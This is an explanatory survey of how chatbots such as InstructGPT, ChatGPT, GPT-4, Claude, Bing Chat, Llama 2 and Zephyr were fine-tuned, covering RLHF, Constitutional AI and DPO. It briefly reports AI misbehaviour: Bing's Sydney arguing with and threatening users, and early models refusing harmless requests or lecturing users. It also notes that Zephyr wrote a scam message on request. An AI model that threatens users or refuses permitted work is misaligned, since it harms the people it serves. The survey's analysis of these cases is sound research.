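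It is hard to tell from these models whether RLHF causes mode collapse. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports more of it in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which gave more varied responses than base models. But a reader who had worked with samples commented on the post that text-davinci-003 seemed much more collapsed than text-davinci-002. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, since Janus had found that mode collapse depended heavily on the prompt. Even a consistent difference between the two models would not show that RLHF had caused it. Testing that would require training two copies of one base model on the same prompts and feedback, one with FeedME and the other with PPO.

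### Did OpenAI lie?

In February 2025, people argued about the episode on LessWrong, where Janus had posted the correction. One contributor accused OpenAI of lying about its research. The January 2022 announcement had said that OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with RLHF and that InstructGPT models were the new default on the API. The contributor argued that OpenAI had misled people for the ten months between that announcement and the publication of the index, and challenged others to name anyone who had understood the situation correctly during that time.

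The reply was that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in the InstructGPT paper, but that people who did not read the documentation very carefully could easily think it was. According to this reply, individual researchers corrected the mistake, but OpenAI as an organisation did little to do so.

It is hard to prove that OpenAI lied, because its footnote disclosed that the deployed models used another method. But "slightly different" was a poor description of a method that left out reinforcement learning, which the announcement had called its core technique. OpenAI also released text-davinci-002 without explaining its training, and the index seems to have been the first public account of the method OpenAI had promised to describe. That omission is easier to criticise than the announcement's wording, because even a careful reader could not have found the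 right answer anywhere. Honovich and colleagues guessed wrong even though they had noticed in May 2022 that the API documentation did not identify the models.

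## What was disclosed about ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after text-davinci-003, and this time it named the training method at launch. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google released their own chatbots within four months. The companies disclosed very different amounts about how they adapted their models. Anthropic published the most detailed account, but it describes research models rather than Claude.

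### ChatGPT's launch post

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model" to InstructGPT. It used the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data:

1. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions written by a model.
2. OpenAI converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue, mixed in the new conversations and fine-tuned an initial model on the result.
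3. Trainers talked to the chatbot. OpenAI picked one of its messages at random and sampled several alternatives, which trainers ranked.
4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to fine-tune the chatbot with PPO. It went through the process several times.

The post gives no number of conversations, rankings or trainers and no model sizes, and OpenAI published no paper to fill the gaps.

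The launch post also identifies the model OpenAI started from only as one in the GPT-3.5 series, "which finished training in early 2022". Two models in that series fit the date: code-davinci-002, which OpenAI called a base model, and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had already adapted with FeedME. If OpenAI started from text-davinci-002, the post leaves out one stage of ChatGPT's adaptation.

OpenAI was more open about side effects. It attributed ChatGPT's wordiness partly to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive. False statements were harder to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check against. Demonstrations could make the problem worse, since the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which may differ from what the trainer knows. For instance, if a trainer writes an answer with a date that the model never learned in pretraining,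 the model is trained to state a date confidently whether or not it knows one.

A sample in the post shows the kind of change OpenAI wanted. When a prompt said that Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT wrote that he had died in 1506, then described a hypothetical visit. OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT identified false premises. OpenAI also ran a separate moderation system that could warn about or block unsafe content, so some of the product's behaviour came from outside the model.

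The launch post describes only the first version of ChatGPT. By March 2023 OpenAI was comparing GPT-4 with three earlier versions of ChatGPT, and a note now at the top of the post says that ChatGPT has "evolved substantially since then". Results for ChatGPT therefore need a date to identify the version tested.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms that GPT-4 was pretrained to predict the next token on public and licensed data and was then fine-tuned with RLHF. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no further details about the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method.

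OpenAI disclosed more about the adaptation than that list suggests. The system card, a long appendix on risks, describes the same three stages used for InstructGPT. It also distinguishes GPT-4-early, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, from GPT-4-launch, which had further training to be helpful and harmless. OpenAI published results for both the base model and the RLHF model on some tests, including exams and calibration.

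The main new technique dealt with refusals. After ordinary RLHF, OpenAI's models still answered some dangerous requests and refused some harmless ones. An early GPT-4 gave a general outline in reply to a question about making a bomb, yet would not tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI thought such faults could arise when its instructions to labelers had been too vague. It added rule-based reward models, which are copies of GPT-4 that classify responses according to written rules:

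1. People write a rubric in the style of a multiple-choice question. In OpenAI's example, a response can be a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (evasive or rambling, for instance), a response with disallowed content, or a safe response that does not refuse.
2. The model in training responds to a prompt that OpenAI has already sorted as harmful or as safe to answer.
3. The rule-based reward model receives the rubric, the response and sometimes the prompt, and chooses a category.
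4. On a harmful prompt, the model in training earns a reward for refusing. On a safe prompt, it earns a reward for not refusing.

These rewards supplemented the usual reward during reinforcement learning. The early reply about cigarettes would earn no extra reward, because the question is safe to answer. The later GPT-4 advised against smoking and then listed places to buy cheaper cigarettes.

OpenAI also used GPT-4 to produce preference data. The model listed the unsupported claims in one of its own responses and rewrote the response without them. If a second check found no such claims in the rewrite, OpenAI could add the original and the rewrite to the reward model's training data as a comparison. GPT-4's training therefore used more than human feedback, since a model made some of the judgements by following instructions that people wrote.

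According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure does not isolate the effect of the rule-based reward models, because GPT-4 also had a different base model, more safety prompts and extra supervised data. Some of the new data came from more than 50 outside experts who had tried to make the model misbehave. OpenAI used it, for example, to make GPT-4 better at refusing to explain how to make dangerous chemicals. The report gives neither the number of comparisons nor the weight of each reward, so nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the procedure.

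### Claude and Constitutional AI

Anthropic described its methods in much more detail. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in April 2022, describes fairly standard RLHF. In some conversations, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. In others, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response. The assistant often gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" on sensitive subjects, because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion.

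*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harm with a model's judgements, guided by 16 short written principles for each of the method's two stages.

The supervised stage starts with a model trained by RLHF for helpfulness only, which therefore tends to comply with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an invented app. The researchers then prompt the same model to identify what is harmful in its response, and it answers that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When prompted to rewrite the response, it advises the user against doing so. The researchers repeat the critique and revision, drawing a principle at random each time. Finally, they fine-tune a base model on the revised responses, without the critiques, and on ordinary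 helpful responses.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt. Another model, usually a base model, receives both as options (A) and (B) and chooses between them according to a principle, such as picking what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. Its choices become preference data for a reward model, and the rest of training is the same as in RLHF. Bai and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

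| Data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for supervised stage | 42,496 written by people, 140,335 by a model | 135,296 written by people |
| Responses to copy | 4 revisions per prompt | 2 per prompt, from the helpful RLHF model |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 182,831, judged by a model | 135,296, judged by people |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 491,142 written by a model | 474,300 written by a model |

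The model's judgements also differ from a crowdworker's in form, because they are probabilities. Suppose it gives (A) a probability of 0.3 and (B) a probability of 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. If p is the rescaled probability for (A) and d is the reward model's score for (A) minus its score for (B), the loss for the pair is:

loss = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))]

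The loss is lowest when σ(d) = p, which here means a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. If the label were simply "A is better", a larger difference would always reduce the loss.

When Bai and colleagues let the judging model reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This limit reduces a judgement of 98% to 60%, which lowers the implied score difference from about 3.9 to 0.4.

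Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than the ones trained with RLHF, and the new models were almost never evasive. But the evaluation instructions favoured the new models, because Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older human data used to train the RLHF models had rewarded evasion. When trained too much, the new models scolded users or added stock phrases telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

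Constitutional AI still relied on people to choose the principles, write many of the prompts and judge helpfulness, and the model that produced the first responses had already been trained with RLHF. Ticking both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF for a model trained this way is therefore correct, though the ticks don't show where the judgements about harm came from.

### From Anthropic's papers to the product

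In the model card published with Claude 2 in July 2023, Anthropic stated that its Claude models were trained with unsupervised learning, RLHF and both stages of Constitutional AI. It added that some of the human feedback data used to fine-tune Claude was already public, alongside its earlier research. Anthropic had also published a list of principles for Claude in May 2023. The paper "Constitutional AI" cannot by itself establish how Claude was trained, because it came out three months before Claude and reported experiments on models of up to 52 billion parameters.

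The model card does not give Claude's size, the amount of preference data or the balance between human and model judgements, so the figures in the table above may not apply to Claude or Claude 2. Credo AI's *Anthropic Claude*, a product profile by a company that sells AI governance software, also warns that the released model probably differs in critical ways from those in Anthropic's research reports.

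Anthropic disclosed a little more in later documents. In an appendix on Claude 2.1, it stated that this version was "not a new base model", so the differences from Claude 2 must come from later training or from the surrounding software. In the 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic wrote that "like its predecessors" the family used methods "such as unsupervised learning and Constitutional AI". This confirms that earlier Claude models used Constitutional AI, but "such as" means they may also have used other methods.

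### PaLM 2 and Bard

Google's technical report on PaLM 2, published in May 2023, distinguishes the pretrained models from fine-tuned variants and from the products built on them. Google warned readers not to expect a product to match the report's results exactly, because products usually process text before and after it passes through the model, and the models may change.

The PaLM 2 report includes results for Flan-PaLM 2, an instruction-tuned variant, so the conversational model chat-bison-001 was not the only PaLM 2 model with instruction tuning. These results do not show how Google trained text-bison-001, or whether it used RLHF on either API model.

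Google's chatbot Bard complicates the record because it kept its name when its model changed. It opened to the public in March 2023 with a small version of LaMDA and moved to PaLM 2 in May. LaMDA's fine-tuning on crowdworkers' ratings is well documented, but that documentation doesn't apply to Bard after the switch. In September 2023 Google announced that it had applied reinforcement learning to the PaLM 2 model in Bard, "based on your feedback". That sounds like RLHF, but it could also mean only that Google used complaints from users to decide what to work on, and that the reward came from somewhere else. The announcement covers the updated Bard, not the PaLM 2 models that Google had released in May.

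### Guessing how Bing Chat was trained

Microsoft disclosed least of all about the chatbot it added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Its launch announcement described the underlying model only as a "next-generation" OpenAI model, more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. Microsoft confusingly called its own techniques for working with that model "the Prometheus model". Search Engine Land's *Microsoft explains how Bing AI Chat uses ChatGPT and Search with Prometheus* quotes a Microsoft executive who also called Prometheus an AI model, one that combined Bing's search results with OpenAI's GPT models.

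Within days, users posted conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, argued with or threatened them. Fortune (2023) found a similar complaint from India on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The user reported that Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had been testing in India since late 2020.

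ChatGPT rarely behaved like Bing Chat, so people looked for a difference in training. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger was surprised at how poor Bing's fine-tuning seemed. He also raised the more worrying possibility that Bing used a larger model and that such faults are harder to train out of larger models.

The writer Gwern Branwen proposed in a comment that Bing's model was a GPT-4 without RLHF, which Microsoft had quickly fine-tuned on sample dialogues. Bing often repeated itself, as base models do. When a conversation went wrong, it tended to get worse, whereas ChatGPT usually returned to its normal manner. Branwen also thought Microsoft had too little time to build its own RLHF process and that OpenAI would not have shared its feedback data. Willison shared the comment with his readers and wrote that it matched some of his own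 suspicions.

The part about GPT-4 was right. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running "an early version" of it for five weeks, as GeekWire reported. The part about RLHF is much less certain:

- Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, recalled in an article by Alice Chambers that testers had probed "the raw model" in the summer of 2022. This shows that Microsoft had access to a version with little or no safety training, but that was about half a year before the launch.
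- At the launch event, Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering, said it was working with OpenAI to improve the model's behaviour "through fine-tuning". Researchers use that term for supervised training and for RLHF.
- Around 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin of the Bing team wrote that a new choice of chat styles involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Some version of Bing therefore had RLHF by then, though perhaps not the one from early February.
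- The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the unfinished GPT-4 without more training. Branwen took this as confirmation, but "more training" could mean more RLHF as easily as a first round of it.

"An early version" could mean the instruction-tuned GPT-4-early from OpenAI's system card, which would fit Branwen's guess well. Microsoft did not say so, and the phrase could describe any checkpoint before the release.

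Bing's erratic behaviour had other possible causes. Microsoft found that very long conversations could make Bing repetitive or change its tone, and limited their length. Parakhin blamed a fault that confused the model about who had said what, so that it continued an argument. Bing also read search results, which soon included news stories about Sydney's outbursts. Any of these could have affected a model with RLHF too. A few months earlier, researchers had wrongly concluded that text-davinci-002 was trained with RLHF because its answers were suspiciously uniform. Branwen's inference from erratic answers to a lack of RLHF has the same weakness.

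Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on responsible AI from April, describes how the product handles a user's message. The model receives the message along with the recent conversation, search results and a "metaprompt" of standing instructions, while classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and responses. These safeguards are added to a model that has already been trained, and the document does not describe that training. By February 2024, Microsoft (2024) had renamed the product Copilot in Bing and updated the document, but the account of how the product worked was almost word for word the same.

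## How were LLaMA and Llama 2 adapted?

In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, and within three weeks people outside the company were adapting them. In July, Meta released the base model Llama 2 together with Llama 2-Chat, which it had adapted itself using instruction tuning and RLHF.

### LLaMA and LLaMA-I

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) introduced four base models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The team trained the two smaller models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, using only publicly available data. To reduce the compute needed to run the models, they trained small models for longer than was usual. LLaMA 13B outscored GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, and it could run on a single graphics chip.

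Touvron and colleagues made LLaMA-I in a single instruction-tuning experiment, briefly fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA with the procedure Google had used for Flan-PaLM. Its score on MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM had gained a similar amount from instruction tuning, rising from 55.1% to 59.6%. Touvron and colleagues wrote that LLaMA 65B could already follow basic instructions and that tuning improved this ability, but they reported scores for LLaMA-I only on MMLU.

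### The leak

Meta approved applicants for LLaMA case by case, according to CyberScoop. In early March somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread through torrents, a form of file sharing with no central server to shut down. One person used Meta's own code repository to ask the company to add a torrent link. OpenAI had cited the risk of losing control of a released model when it chose to sell access to GPT-3 through an API.

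The leaked models were base models, and people first worked on getting them to run on ordinary hardware. Willison recorded their progress in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On 12 March a developer released Dalai, a program for running LLaMA on a home computer. On 13 March another developer had LLaMA running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and a day later it ran on an older Pixel 5 at one second per token.

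### Alpaca: examples from text-davinci-003

Also on 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford announced *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions and responses for less than $600. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated these examples through self-instruct, a method in which developers show a strong model a few seed examples, ask it for similar ones and repeat until they have a large set.

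The Stanford team compared Alpaca and text-davinci-003 blind, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The news site The Decoder reported in *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* that Alpaca made up more facts.

Alpaca had only supervised fine-tuning, but it learned to copy responses from text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF, and could have picked up some of RLHF's effects that way. The near-tie therefore doesn't establish that RLHF helps but is not essential, though a LessWrong post, also titled *Alpaca*, took it as evidence for that.

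Stanford held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta about releasing them, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. It later published only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, so running Alpaca also required LLaMA's weights.

### Vicuna: conversations with ChatGPT

Researchers at UC Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and UC San Diego then released Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on conversations that people had posted to ShareGPT, 70,000 of them according to The Decoder's *Vicuna*. Users had written the requests and ChatGPT the responses, often over several turns, whereas a model had written both the requests and the responses in Alpaca's examples.

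LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at around $300. That figure excludes the most expensive work, which was Meta's pretraining of LLaMA 13B, at about 135,000 GPU-hours, and OpenAI's training of the model that produced ChatGPT's responses.

The Vicuna team evaluated their model by asking GPT-4 to judge answers from several chatbots. They reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Bard, and that it beat LLaMA and Alpaca in more than 90% of cases. A footnote to the "90%" in their title calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but people often repeated the number without the footnote.

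The name "Vicuna" can refer to a model based on either LLaMA or Llama 2. The project's PyPI page lists Vicuna v1.5, from August 2023, as based on Llama 2.

### What a model inherits from ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training brings a small model close to ChatGPT. They trained their own imitation models, starting from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, instead of testing Alpaca or Vicuna. Their largest source of data, like Vicuna's, was ShareGPT, and they added ChatGPT responses from a research dataset and public Discord channels.

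Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers to 255 prompts as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers then tested the models' factual knowledge with Natural Questions, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations and answers | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

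General imitation lowered both scores. Training on the narrower dataset, about 6,000 examples that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, closed nearly two-thirds of the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT. Format may explain part of both changes, because the test counts only exact matches with a reference answer. This favours a model trained on answers of a few words over one trained on conversation.

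The models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second response from ChatGPT contained a list 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a reinforcement learning technique with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitation model's was completely wrong.

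Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowdworkers had mistaken style for accuracy. They also found that imitation models wrote less toxic text because they had learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. A developer could therefore get some of the effect of OpenAI's safety training without collecting any safety data.

The study does not rule out better imitation, since the researchers used only supervised training and noted that having the closed model provide feedback for RLHF might work better. They also pointed to a lasting problem for research. Even when anyone can download an imitation model and its training data, the responses in that data come from a closed model whose own training is unknown.

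### Llama 2-Chat: demonstrations and comparisons

Meta collected its own human feedback for Llama 2-Chat. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) began with base models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. For the supervised stage, they first used public instruction data, including Google's Flan data, but found much of it too uniform and too low in quality for training a chatbot. Results improved when they set aside millions of these examples and used a few thousand written by their own annotators. OpenAI had seen a similar result with InstructGPT.

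The Llama 2 researchers stopped collecting supervised examples at 27,540. They had compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's answers and found that the model's were often just as good, so it made more sense to spend the money on collecting human preferences.

For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read responses from two versions of the model and chose one. The annotator also rated the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better or unsure". Meta collected 1,418,091 of these comparisons, about 51 for every supervised example. It added roughly 1.5 million public comparisons, including data released by OpenAI and Anthropic.

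Annotators compared responses from the latest models in weekly batches. This mattered because a reward model trained only on older responses becomes less reliable at scoring the chatbot's responses as the chatbot changes.

### Two reward models

A response can be helpful but unsafe, such as accurate instructions for making a bomb. For Llama 2, Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses for helpfulness and safety under separate guidelines, and trained a reward model for each. Both reward models were initialised from chat model checkpoints so that they would contain the same information as the chat model. Without that information, a reward model might give a high score to a response containing a made-up claim.

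Meta's researchers changed the loss that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT's reward model by adding a margin, m:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin is larger when the annotator expressed a stronger preference. Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the other 1.0. A margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69, so training pushes the scores further apart.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with Meta's annotators on comparisons held out from training.

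| Judge | Helpfulness comparisons | Safety comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.1% |

These figures are lower than the roughly 70% for InstructGPT's reward models, partly because many of Meta's pairs were nearly tied. When annotators had rated one response significantly better, the helpfulness model matched their choice on 80.7% of helpfulness pairs and the safety model on 94.3% of safety pairs. On the closest pairs, both models matched the annotators' choice only about 55% of the time.

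During reinforcement learning with PPO, Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. For example, a reply to an ordinary cooking question with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.7 would be scored 0.7. If the reply's safety score were 0.1, it would be scored 0.1, regardless of its helpfulness score.

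On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses the threshold flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe responses.

### Five rounds of RLHF

Meta trained five versions of Llama 2-Chat, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new comparisons arrived. It used only rejection sampling through RLHF-V4. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter chat model wrote several responses to each prompt, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the response that the best available reward model scored highest.

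For the last version, Meta applied PPO to the checkpoint produced by rejection sampling. PPO generates one response per prompt and updates the model after each batch, so every new batch comes from a slightly different model. Rejection sampling generates many responses to each prompt, all from the model as it stood at the start of the round.

PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so PPO took about 18 to 37 hours in total. The reward included a KL penalty, as in InstructGPT.

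RLHF-V3 was trained only on samples from V2, and the researchers noticed that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. In later rounds they added the best responses from all earlier versions, which they say solved the problem, though they give no figures.

Early versions also tended to stop following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. After V3, Meta addressed this with a technique it called Ghost Attention. The researchers attached the instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the model respond. They then removed it from all but the first message and fine-tuned the model to give the same response. For safety, they used Anthropic's context distillation to train the model to answer as if it had been given a safety instruction. They kept an answer written with the instruction only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

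Human raters compared Llama 2-Chat 70B with ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301) on about 4,000 prompts. They preferred Llama 2-Chat in 36% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 32.5%, and called the other 31.5% ties. The results were close, but the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

### Which weights Meta released

Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat as separate downloads, each in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It also trained 34-billion-parameter versions but did not release them, saying it had not had time to test their safety sufficiently. Meta used the supervised examples and comparisons described above only to train Llama 2-Chat, not the base model. Meta warned developers to do further safety tuning before using the base weights in a product.

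*Quo Vadis ChatGPT?* (2024), like Zhao and colleagues' table, does not clearly distinguish the two models. It describes "Llama 2" as trained with RLHF in much the same way as ChatGPT.

Meta's list of released models contains only the base and Chat weights, not the two reward models, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning or the earlier RLHF versions. Meta also did not publish its 1.4 million comparisons. Outsiders can compare the base and Chat models, but they cannot see what each stage contributed or repeat Meta's training.

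The comparison is also harder to interpret for the smaller models, because Meta ran rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller ones on its responses. Llama 2-Chat 7B therefore differs from Llama 2 7B partly because it learned from a model ten times its size.

### DPO: preferences without a reward model

Few groups outside the large companies could repeat a process with two reward models and PPO. In May 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) presented a much simpler way to train on preference data. The method, known as DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to raise the reward while a KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference model, usually the one from supervised fine-tuning.

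For any reward r, mathematics gives the model that best meets this goal:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it in practice. But the formula can also run backwards, from the model to the reward:

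r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward-model loss uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), which therefore cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model being trained, π, and the fixed reference model:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

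At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the other by 6, the difference is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.31. An ordinary reward model has the same loss when it scores the preferred response 1.0 higher than the other, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

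DPO makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. Because the loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, it can fall even if the preferred response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls further.

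The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning. The model trains on a fixed set of pairs and does not have to generate new responses during training. DPO is therefore preference training but not reinforcement learning, so it fits neither column of a table that covers only instruction tuning and RLHF.

GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The evidence from dialogue was weaker because the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the base model, Pythia-2.8B, so they had no good PPO result for comparison. They tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

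### Zephyr: DPO with GPT-4 as the judge

In October 2023, a team at Hugging Face used DPO to turn Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI, into a chatbot. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, needed no human labelers, because OpenAI's models supplied both the examples and the preferences:

1. They took UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5-turbo. A first model trained on all of it made mistakes in capitalisation and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The researchers filtered the set down to about 200,000 conversations and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on those.
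2. They took UltraFeedback, in which several models had answered 64,000 prompts and GPT-4 had rated four responses to each. The highest-rated response became the preferred one, and a random choice from the other three became the rejected one.
3. They ran DPO on these pairs, passing through the data three times.

The training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 chips. The researchers also trained shorter versions from the same base model to find out which steps mattered. They used two tests: MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which measures the share of answers preferred to those of text-davinci-003. GPT-4 was the judge for both.

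| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more on the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO on its own did badly, partly because the model never learned the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate turns. The method in the third row resembles OpenAI's FeedME, with GPT-4 in place of human raters, and its scores fell. DPO used the same ratings but also trained the model on the rejected responses, and it did better.

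Tunstall and colleagues describe DPO's gain over supervised fine-tuning as large on both tests. The gain is clear on MT-Bench, but the 0.4-point difference on AlpacaEval is well within the margin of error.

The finished model, Zephyr-7B, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Llama 2-Chat 70B at 6.86, but it scored lower on MMLU (61.4% against 69.8%) and was weak at mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades MT-Bench and had also rated Zephyr's training data, and the researchers acknowledged that it is known to favour models trained on its own output. They did not try to make Zephyr safe, and when asked for a scam text message, it wrote one, followed by a disclaimer.

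### Mistral 7B Instruct: supervised tuning only

Mistral AI had already released its own adapted version of the same base model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face's website and called it a "simple and preliminary demonstration". They described no preference training. They also didn't name the datasets, so readers can't tell from the paper which examples the model learned from or whether a closed model wrote them. One of Tunstall and colleagues' tables marks Mistral 7B Instruct's training method as not public, but another lists it as supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's output.

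Mistral 7B Instruct was tuned without RLHF but scored 6.84 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.65 for Llama 2-Chat 13B, which had RLHF. Visitors to a public comparison website preferred Mistral's answers 5,020 times and Llama's 4,143 times. For safety, Mistral AI suggested adding a standing instruction to each prompt, though anyone running the weights can leave it out. With the instruction, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in a test, but its MT-Bench score fell to 6.58.

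In Zephyr's experiments, adding one round of DPO to a supervised model raised its score from 6.64 to 7.00. This is better evidence for DPO than Zephyr's higher score of 7.34, because the two models in that comparison both started from Mistral 7B but also differed in their supervised data.

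## What did each kind of adaptation change?

Studies that adapt several copies of one base model can show what each stage of training added, as Zephyr's experiments did for DPO. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares more methods this way. It fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with responses by text-davinci-003, collected human preferences between the tuned model's own responses, and tried several ways of using those preferences. Crowdworkers then compared each resulting model with text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions.

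| Training of LLaMA 7B | Preferred to text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 44.3% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 40.7% |
| Supervised (10,000), then more on the preferred responses | 37.9% |
| Supervised (10,000), then rejection sampling from 1,024 responses | 50.7% |
| Supervised (10,000), then PPO | 55.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 38 of the 49 points between the base model and the PPO model, and PPO for the other 11. Some of PPO's share may be due to length, because the average response grew from 278 to 637 characters and the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer responses.

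The method in the fourth row imitates OpenAI's FeedME, and it did worse than stopping after the supervised stage, as in Zephyr's similar test. The imitation is rough because it trains on the better of two responses even when both are poor, whereas OpenAI kept only top-rated responses.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

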